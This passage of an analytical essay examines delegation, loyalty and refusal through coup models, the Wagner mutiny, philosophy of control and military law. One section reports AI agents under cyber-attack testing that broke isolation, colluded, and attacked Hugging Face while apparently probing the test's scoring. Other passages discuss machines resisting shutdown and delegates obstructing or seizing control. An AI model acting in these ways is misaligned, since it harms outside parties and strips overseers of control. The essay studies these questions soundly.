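Even if ability brings no motive to rebel, it raises the price of being wrong about the motive. Count a missed train as a loss of 1, and let *h* be the harm a defiant chauffeur does. With the earlier figures, the visitor loses 0.30 per trip on average by driving, and delegating is better only if

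$$0.05\,(1 - q) + q\,h < 0.30, \quad \text{so} \quad q < \frac{0.25}{h - 0.05}$$

If a defiant chauffeur can only make the visitor late, *h* is 1 and the limit on *q* is about 26 per cent, as before. If he can do a thousand times as much harm, the limit falls to about one in 4,000. A perfect chauffeur would hardly change this, because he could save the visitor at most the 0.30 the visitor would lose by driving. The benefit of a better delegate is limited by how badly the controller would do alone, but the harm has no such limit and depends on what the delegate can do and what the controller has put within its reach.

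### The guard who can depose the ruler

Political scientists call the military version of this problem the guardianship dilemma. A ruler needs an army to deal with enemies, but an army strong enough to do that can also remove the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev cite findings that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A ruler can avoid this risk by keeping the army weak, or by having none, as Costa Rica does, but is then exposed to other enemies.

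McMahon and Slantchev argue that a general who seizes power must then face the same enemy the ruler faced. They say this is overlooked in the usual view, which holds that a ruler is most at risk from the army when a serious threat forces the ruler to strengthen it.

Their model has a ruler and a general. The ruler chooses a general of competence *θ* and gives him military resources *m*. The general receives a benefit *b* from the present regime, on a scale from 0 for someone dead or in prison to 1 for a person who rules. If he attempts a coup, he pays a cost *c* and fights the ruler's own guards, whose strength is 1. Whoever is in charge afterwards faces a threat of size *T*. The general's chances of beating the guards and the threat are

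$$p_R = \frac{\theta m}{\theta m + 1}, \qquad p_T = \frac{\theta m}{\theta m + T}$$

A loyal general keeps *b* only if he beats the threat, so loyalty is worth $p_T\,b$ to him. A rebel has to win both fights and pay the cost, so a coup is worth $p_R\,p_T - c$. He rebels if

$$p_T\,(p_R - b) > c$$

A larger threat lowers $p_T$ and so makes a coup less attractive. If, for example, *θ* is 1, *m* is 4, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.2, the general's chance of beating the guards is 80 per cent.

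| Size of the threat | Chance of beating it | Value of staying loyal | Value of a coup | The general's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.24 | 0.44 | Coup |
| 4 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.20 | Coup |
| 12 | 25% | 0.075 | 0 | Loyalty |

A general with a given army rebels when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when the enemy is strong. A ruler can therefore keep a bigger army loyal when the threat is greater. With these figures, the largest army that stays loyal is about 1.6 when the threat is 1, and about 6.5 when it is 12. McMahon and Slantchev find that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always secure loyalty with some mix of benefits for the general and limits on the army, though this sometimes makes the army less effective. This holds even though they assume that every general would take power if he could do so without risk.

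The dilemma returns when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does, which is common because assessing threats is part of a general's job. A ruler who misjudges the threat may provide an army that is large enough to make a coup attractive or too weak to defend him. Suppose he expects a threat of 12 and provides an army of 6. If the general knows that the threat is only 1, a coup is worth 0.53 to him and loyalty 0.26. If the ruler instead expects a threat of 1 and provides an army of 1.6, the general stays loyal, but if the threat turns out to be 12, he has a 12 per cent chance of beating it, compared with 33 per cent with the larger army.

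The model also counts against a common belief that nervous rulers should appoint loyal incompetents. A general's chances against the ruler depend on his competence multiplied by his resources, so a general who is twice as good with half the resources is no more dangerous and costs less. The ruler should therefore hire the better general and give him a smaller army. Machiavelli leaves out this option when he compares able and useless captains, because he treats skill as the only thing that varies.

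Some evidence suggests that danger encourages loyalty. In an erratum to the article, McMahon and Slantchev cite two studies that found coups less likely when a country was at war or in a crisis. That fits the model, although war may also keep officers busy at the front, far from the capital.

Other research suggests that loyalty can come from the relationship between a ruler and the commanders. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine study regimes that began as rebellions, which tend to last a long time. Rebel leaders have to delegate control to their commanders to win battles. The long history between leaders and commanders then makes promises to share power believable after the victory.

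McMahon and Slantchev's result depends on the rebel having to face the same enemy as the ruler. In their model he can't make peace with that enemy, though a real general might. The result also doesn't apply to every delegate. A chauffeur who steals the car doesn't take on the owner's enemies, and a clever machine's goals might not depend on who threatens its owner. The model therefore weakens the dilemma mainly for guards whose fate is tied to the state they guard.

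### The Wagner mutiny

Some governments spread the risk by arming groups outside the regular forces. Carey, Colaresi and Mitchell (2016), in *Risk Mitigation, Regime Security, and Militias*, argue that such groups can offset the risk of a coup. The Russian state paid the Wagner Group, a private military company, to fight in Ukraine and elsewhere. In May 2023 Wagner captured the city of Bakhmut after months of fighting. In June the defence ministry ordered irregular units to sign contracts with the ministry by 1 July. Signing would have ended Wagner's independence, and its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, refused.

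On 23 June Prigozhin announced a march against the military leadership. His men took over the army's headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several Russian aircraft and sent a column towards Moscow. They turned back the next day, after the president of Belarus helped arrange a deal. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

The captain fits Machiavelli's account of the able mercenary leader who endangers his employer. His men were capable enough to take Bakhmut, and also to take a headquarters. They had been useful to the state for months but turned on it when it tried to bring them back under its command, which is a clear example of the objection about recall.

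The mutiny counts against the claim that a serious enemy makes guards loyal, because it happened during a major war. It doesn't refute the model, in which loyalty also depends on *b*. In the illustration, a general with an army of 6 facing a threat of 12 stays loyal when *b* is 0.3, but rebels if it falls to 0.1. The order to sign contracts threatened most of what Prigozhin gained from the existing arrangement. He may also have thought the war less dangerous to his own position than the ministry was.

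The case only partly supports Machiavelli. Prigozhin said he wanted to remove the military leaders, not the president, and the march lasted about a day. Most of the regular army neither joined nor stopped him. The state lost control of Wagner and a city for some hours, then recovered both.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill in cyber attacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

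Wiener's war game is a closer parallel here than his clever slave. METR's account suggests that the agents were pursuing a score, not freedom or power over OpenAI, and that in doing so they harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. Their ability still mattered. Less able agents would probably have failed to break in, but OpenAI couldn't have learned much about intrusion by testing them. About 500 agents didn't take part, though, so ability alone is unlikely to explain why the others did.

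Part of Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio's view still holds after the incident. The fault was that the agents failed to respond to reasons that anyone involved would have thought decisive, such as the reasons not to attack outsiders. The lack of direct control over each agent wasn't the fault, since directing them all by hand would have made the test pointless.

Overall control was also missing for a time. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them. The first part of the takeover time, noticing that something was wrong, therefore took about nine days, while the attack lasted only three.

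## Whether a delegate ought to be able to refuse

A passenger may resent a chauffeur who refuses to turn left, but nobody should want a chauffeur who couldn't refuse an order to drive into a crowd. Whether resistance is only a cost to the controller depends partly on what the delegate does instead of obeying. Suppose a dispatcher orders a courier to deliver a parcel, and the courier believes it contains stolen goods. The courier can refuse in at least four ways:

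| Form of refusal | What the courier does | What the dispatcher can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Declining | Hands the parcel back | Send another courier |
| Reporting | Tells the firm's owner or the police | Send the parcel, but may have to answer for it |
| Obstructing | Locks the parcel away and hides the key | Deliver it only after finding the key |
| Seizing control | Locks the dispatcher out of the system and directs the other couriers | Nothing, until someone restores access |

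The courier can also combine these, or deliver the parcel and report the order anyway.

### Controlling oneself and controlling others

People who write about control over machines usually value it as a means to safety, so they tend to assume that more control is better. Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom. Many philosophers, including the Stoics, have thought self-control good in itself. Kant counted it as part of a person's "inner worth", though he thought it unconditionally good only in someone with a good will.

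Nyholm considers control over another adult bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case, though he allows that people may control children and animals. Pettit's idea of standby control helps explain why even gentle control can be objectionable. He argues that a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow and the slave would have to obey.

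If Nyholm is right, a delegate's ability to refuse is valuable regardless of results. An employer who secretly gave a chauffeur a drug that made disobedience impossible might arrive on time more often, but would seriously wrong the chauffeur even if every order was sensible.

Nyholm, by contrast, suggests that when a program extends a person's own agency, pursuing goals that are really its user's, controlling it can count as a form of self-control. Losing control of such a program is then a little like getting drunk and losing control of a car. On this view, a refusal by the program would have no value in itself.

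Nyholm's dilemma concerns machines that are persons, or that look and behave enough like people to represent them. Leaving such a machine uncontrolled may be unsafe, but controlling it means controlling a person, or doing something that symbolises controlling one. Nyholm doubts that any robot will have a humanlike mind, so he is mainly interested in the symbolism. One example is Erica, a robot that Hiroshi Ishiguro built to look like a woman. In Nyholm's view, complete control over Erica wouldn't wrong the robot, but it would represent something that is deeply wrong between people. He therefore advises against giving robots a human form without a strong reason, such as a therapeutic use.

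The symbolic version of the dilemma is much weaker than the version about real persons. An actor who plays a slave-owner does nothing wrong by representing one person's control over another, so representation alone can't make control over Erica objectionable. But if a machine were a person, complete control over it would be a form of slavery.

### Control within a role

The philosopher Daniela Vacek has made two replies to Nyholm. One is that nobody wants complete control. A jealous man may want to decide whom his partner meets and what she wears, but not how often she blinks, and supervising every detail would leave him no time for anything else. Someone who settled every detail of what an AI system did would likewise lose most of the benefit of having it. People want *considerable* control, which is extensive and robust enough for the context. But Vacek accepts that considerable control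 is enough to raise Nyholm's problem, since the jealous man's control is bad even though it isn't complete.

Vacek also replies that considerable control over people is often proper. Employers direct staff, parents bring up children, and the head of a research project makes sure that its members do the work. But each role also limits this control. An employer may check an employee's work but shouldn't interfere with their religion, and a teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class but may not make the pupil bully a classmate. Vacek suggests that similar limits could apply to control over an advanced robot. The owner of a robot built for emotional support could make sure that it was safe and therapeutic, but probably shouldn't force it to utter slurs or destroy itself.

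Limits of this kind don't fully answer Nyholm. An enslaved cook whose owner gives orders only about meals is still a slave, even though the orders cover no more than a restaurant manager's would. The manager's control is acceptable partly because a restaurant cook can refuse to serve spoiled meat and can quit. Children mostly can't leave their parents, but parents are supposed to control them for their own good, and less as they grow up.

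If a machine were a person, its makers could give it a narrow role, no life outside that role and no way to resign. They might have built it to want the role. Letting it decline orders would remove part of the objection to controlling it. It would also be less dangerous than the dilemma suggests, because its owners could give the task to someone else. The serious danger comes from a machine that obstructs people or seizes control. Nyholm's argument therefore supports a person's freedom to decline and to leave, but doesn't by itself support obstructing the controller.

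### Orders that soldiers must refuse

Soldiers can't quit during a battle, but the law doesn't require them to obey every order. In March 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. William Calley, a lieutenant who led a platoon there, said he had followed orders, but a court martial convicted him of murder. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, says the case made clear that following an order is no defence if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it was unlawful. A teaching text from the ICRC, the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, gives a similar test, under which soldiers are guilty of a war crime if they knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, what made the order unlawful.

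The ICRC text bases the duty to refuse on a "higher loyalty, to your State and its laws". A lieutenant who orders a private to shoot prisoners is also a delegate of the state, which never authorized that order. A private who refuses disobeys the lieutenant but does what the state wants, provided the state wants its laws followed. Refusal can therefore protect a controller at the top of a chain of command from a delegate in the middle.

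An American soldier may be punished for disobeying an order that turns out to be lawful, or for a crime committed by obeying an unlawful one. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the military code contains no criminally enforced duty to disobey unlawful orders, although the profession strongly expects soldiers to do so. The code does punish disobedience to lawful orders, and it presumes that an order to perform a military duty is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. MLTF's *Illegal Orders FAQ* (2025), a guide for American service members, says the only way to find out whether an order is lawful is to obey or refuse and see what a court decides afterwards.

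Instructors therefore teach with examples that leave little doubt. In The Bulwark's *Why Mark Kelly's Case Matters*, a former three-star general who oversaw the US Army's initial training describes some, ranging from an order to steal another platoon's paint to an order to shoot captured soldiers because the unit can't take them along.

The general was defending Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain. In 2025 Kelly and five other members of Congress made a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured him for having "counseled disobedience". Rizzo reported in February 2026 that a federal judge had blocked the punishment and that an appeal was likely (*Judge halts Hegseth's bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message*). The judge based the ruling on Kelly's right to free speech, so it didn't settle how ready serving soldiers should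 be to refuse orders.

### Hobbes on the liberty to refuse

Thomas Hobbes also defended some refusals, even though he gave rulers almost unlimited authority. In *Leviathan* (1651), people escape a war of all against all by authorising a sovereign to act for them. They keep no right to dismiss the sovereign, so in the terms used here, they cede control. Yet Hobbes says that even a man justly condemned to death may disobey a command to kill himself, to go without food or medicine, or to let attackers kill him. He argues that people submit to a sovereign to protect their lives, so their submission can't oblige them to stop defending themselves.

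Hobbes has a different test for dangerous or dishonourable tasks. A subject may refuse one unless refusing would defeat the purpose for which people set up the sovereign. A frightened man ordered to fight may therefore send a capable substitute. This is a clear case of declining, because the sovereign still gets a soldier. But a man who has enlisted may not refuse, and nobody may if the country's defence requires everyone who can bear arms.

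Hobbes thinks the sovereign may execute the man for refusing to fight, although the man does no injustice by refusing. Hobbes also allows a condemned man to fight his guards to save himself, but explicitly denies that anyone may resist the sovereign's force to defend another person, even an innocent one. His argument therefore supports declining, and obstructing in self-defence, but not obstructing to protect a third party.

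Hobbes makes Nyholm's dilemma harder. If a machine were a person and switching it off would kill it, it would seem to have the liberty to resist that Hobbes grants a condemned man. Its owners then couldn't make it both safe and free of objectionable control just by letting it decline tasks.

### A delegate who judges every order

A delegate who can refuse may refuse when the controller is right. Unlawful orders are presumably rare, so even if soldiers examined every order carefully, most of the orders they refused might be lawful. Suppose one order in 1,000 is unlawful. For 100,000 orders, the table compares soldiers who refuse any order that seems unlawful with soldiers who refuse only manifestly unlawful ones.

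| | Refuse if it seems unlawful | Refuse only if manifestly unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusing an unlawful order | 95% | 60% |
| Chance of refusing a lawful order | 5% | 0.01% |
| Unlawful orders refused | 95 | 60 |
| Lawful orders refused | 4,995 | About 10 |

With the broader test, about 98 per cent of refusals are mistakes. The stricter test avoids nearly all of them, but soldiers then carry out 40 unlawful orders instead of 5. If those are orders to kill civilians, carrying out the extra 35 may do more harm than thousands of mistaken refusals. On these figures, the stricter test is better only if mistaken refusals do enough harm, as they could in a battle.

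The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives another reason to consider how obvious an error is. People often do better by following an authority than by using their own judgement, because the authority knows more or can coordinate them. They lose that benefit if they rework every question before obeying. But Raz points out that an error can be clear without being large. If someone adds up thirty numbers, only one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong. An error of several thousand may stay hidden until someone repeats the addition.

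A soldier ordered to shoot prisoners can see that the order is wrong without reviewing the general's strategy, but a soldier who suspects that the whole campaign is a mistake would have to redo much of the general's work to find out. Generals also need to know in advance what their units will do. If three platoons have to cross a river together, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing with the plan, all three will cross only about half the time.

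Shulkitas considers orders that are lawful but seem to threaten the constitution, perhaps because each is a small step towards disabling one of its institutions. He doesn't think officers should refuse them, since that would put military judgement above the elected government. He calls a force that is quick to refuse "a catastrophe waiting for an opportunity", but he thinks a force that will carry out any order is dangerous too.

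Shulkitas proposes that the officer put the concern in writing to the commander and send a copy to an inspector general, an official who investigates complaints. The commander still decides whether to go ahead. A single officer often sees only part of a larger pattern, and a written record lets institutions with a wider view compare what different officers have seen.

A delegate can report an objection to an order without refusing to carry it out. If the delegate is wrong, the report does the controller little harm, so the case against refusal hardly applies. But a commander who intends harm can read the objection and carry on, and an inspector general who receives the report may not act in time. Reporting therefore works better against gradual damage than against an order to shoot someone now.

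### Ulysses and his crew

A controller may want a delegate to disobey later orders. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and tells them to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. When he signals for them to free him, two of the men add more rope. The crew unties him once the ship is out of earshot.

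The crew defy Ulysses' present order and obey his earlier one. Anyone who claims that they are serving him has to explain why the earlier order should prevail. A later instruction normally replaces an earlier one, as when a passenger says "the station" and then "no, the airport." But Ulysses predicted that the song would impair his judgement and told the crew exactly which order to ignore. The arrangement also ended when the danger did. Without those limits, a crew could keep any captain tied up and claim to be serving his real wishes.

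The arrangement has a drawback even when the crew are loyal. If Ulysses saw a rock ahead and shouted a warning, his men couldn't hear it. They could reduce that risk by posting a lookout, but they would still miss anything that only he could tell them.

Some psychiatric patients make a similar arrangement, known as a Ulysses contract, in which they ask doctors to treat them in a future episode of illness even if they refuse at the time. The crew can see when they are near the Sirens' island, but doctors have to judge whether an episode has begun. If they wrongly decide that it has, they will be treating a competent person against that person's will.

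When the crew tighten the ropes, they not only refuse Ulysses's order but also obstruct him, and for a while they control the ship. His example therefore supports strong resistance, but only where the controller has asked for it in advance and its purpose limits how long it lasts.

### The negotiator nobody can call off

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gives a different reason for wanting a delegate who won't accept new orders. He argues that a negotiator can gain by being visibly unable to make concessions.

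Suppose a seller would accept £200,000 for a house and a buyer would pay up to £240,000, and each knows the other's limit. The buyer sends an agent to offer £205,000, with no authority to go higher. The buyer makes sure the seller knows this, then leaves for a place with no telephone. The seller can take £205,000 or lose the sale. If the agent could phone for new instructions, the seller might hold out for £220,000, expecting the buyer to pay that rather than lose the house. The power to redirect the agent could therefore cost the buyer £15,000.

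Schelling describes two ways to use an agent to hold firm in a negotiation. One is to give the agent instructions that are hard to change, and the other is to choose an agent with its own reasons to stand firm. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. An agent who lacks the authority to pay more isn't resisting anyone, but an insurer that keeps fighting after the driver has begged it to settle is resisting the driver, who may have benefited from its stubbornness earlier.

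Unlike Ulysses, the buyer expects their later judgement to be sound. Paying £220,000 for a house worth £240,000 to the buyer is sensible if the only alternative is losing it. The buyer still wants to be unable to pay that much, because the seller would exploit a buyer who could.

The method has risks. If the seller has also hired an agent, with orders to accept nothing below £235,000, the two agents can't agree, and both sides lose a sale that would have benefited them. The buyer has also given up control until the negotiation ends, so they can't respond if a surveyor finds that the roof is rotten.

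Schelling's argument supports a delegate who refuses later orders to concede, and who obstructs recall if the other side would exploit it. But it doesn't support letting the delegate judge the original instruction. An agent who thought £205,000 was stingy and might offer more would lose the buyer's advantage.

### Machines set to do what a person may not

Machines can be committed in advance more firmly than most people can. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that people may sometimes program a machine to do something that a person in the same situation would be wrong to do. They point out that programming a machine gives it a disposition, and that other people may change their behaviour because they know about that disposition.

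In one of Francis and Karhu's examples, a police department replaces its hostage negotiators with robots that immediately use lethal force, which will predictably kill the hostages as well as the kidnappers. If would-be kidnappers know this, they will probably take no hostages. Francis and Karhu think programming the robots this way may well be permissible, but that it seems wrong for a human operator to direct such an attack once there are real hostages.

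The robots save lives only if they are an extremely good deterrent. Let *f* be the share of hostages who would die with ordinary negotiators, and let *n* and *n′* be the numbers of people taken hostage without and with the robots. If the robots kill every hostage, they reduce hostage deaths only if

$$n' < f\,n$$

If 5 per cent of hostages would otherwise die, the robots have to prevent more than 95 per cent of hostage-taking. Kidnappers who panic, don't know about the robots or don't mind dying could easily make the policy worse than negotiation, as could false alarms. In a more extreme example, a machine destroys the world if an enemy launches nuclear weapons. Francis and Karhu defend programming a machine this way only if rivals are certain to behave rationally and nothing can go wrong.

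Francis and Karhu's other main argument, which doesn't depend on deterrence, uses a case in which three unconscious patients have a disease that will soon develop in one of three equally likely ways. Each way would spare a different patient and kill the other two. A drug would reverse this, killing the patient who would have survived and saving the others. Once a doctor knows who would survive, giving the drug means knowingly killing that patient to save two, which Francis and Karhu expect most people to reject. But if someone programs a robot in advance to give the drug, each patient's risk of death falls from two-thirds to one-third, so Francis and Karhu conclude that the programming is permissible.

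The philosopher Johann Frick holds that every step of a procedure must be justifiable to each person at the time it happens, even if a machine carries it out. The patient whom the drug will kill could reasonably object at that point. Francis and Karhu reply that a machine isn't a moral agent, so only the human decisions need justifying. If nobody can interfere with the robot after programming it, there is no later human decision to justify.

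An off switch makes this reply less convincing, because a doctor standing beside the robot has to decide whether to let it kill someone. Francis and Karhu recognise that it would be irrational to program a machine while expecting to stop it later. They consider limiting their claim to machines that nobody can stop. They also consider answering that a fair arrangement may justify letting the machine proceed, just as people may stand by the result of a fair lottery.

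If deterrence requires a machine that nobody can stop, it conflicts with the demand for a way to recall a dangerous delegate. A shut-down button might save hostages if the robots malfunctioned, but kidnappers could also hope that somebody would press it. Human officers could also weaken the deterrent by refusing to attack, as many human delegates refused to cheat in the die experiment. The deterrence argument therefore supports a machine that can't refuse the original order and resists later orders to stop, but not one that decides for itself when to resist.

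### The difference between declining and obstructing

Some soldiers at My Lai refused to shoot, but others carried on. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air and landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers. He told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they shot at the villagers, and arranged for other helicopters to fly the group to safety. He also reported the massacre, and commanders then ordered the killing to stop. The soldiers who refused kept out of the crime, but Thompson saved people by obstructing and reporting it.

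Obstruction needs a stronger justification than declining does because the delegate has to be right about more. A soldier who declines has to justify only his own refusal, and if he is wrong, the commander can send someone else. A soldier who obstructs also has to justify stopping everybody else and any new dangers that creates. Thompson risked a gunfight between Americans, but he had strong grounds, since the killing was plainly criminal and would have continued if he had only flown away. If he had seized control of the whole operation, he would also have had to answer for how he used that power.

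Declining can have the same effect as obstruction when nobody else can do the task. If the only surgeon on a ship stops halfway through an operation, the patient may die even though the surgeon has not kept anyone else from helping. Delegates who want to decline without obstructing should therefore say so early, if they can, and hand back whatever a replacement would need. A pilot who objects to a flight should say so at the airport, because once in the air, the pilot has to keep flying until someone else can take over or the aircraft has landed.

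Secretly doing a job badly is closer to obstruction than to declining. In Milgram's telephone experiment, the teachers who secretly gave weaker shocks left the experimenter with no reason to replace them. If they believed the shocks were real, preventing serious harm to the learner could justify the deception. They would have needed less justification to tell the experimenter that they were stopping.
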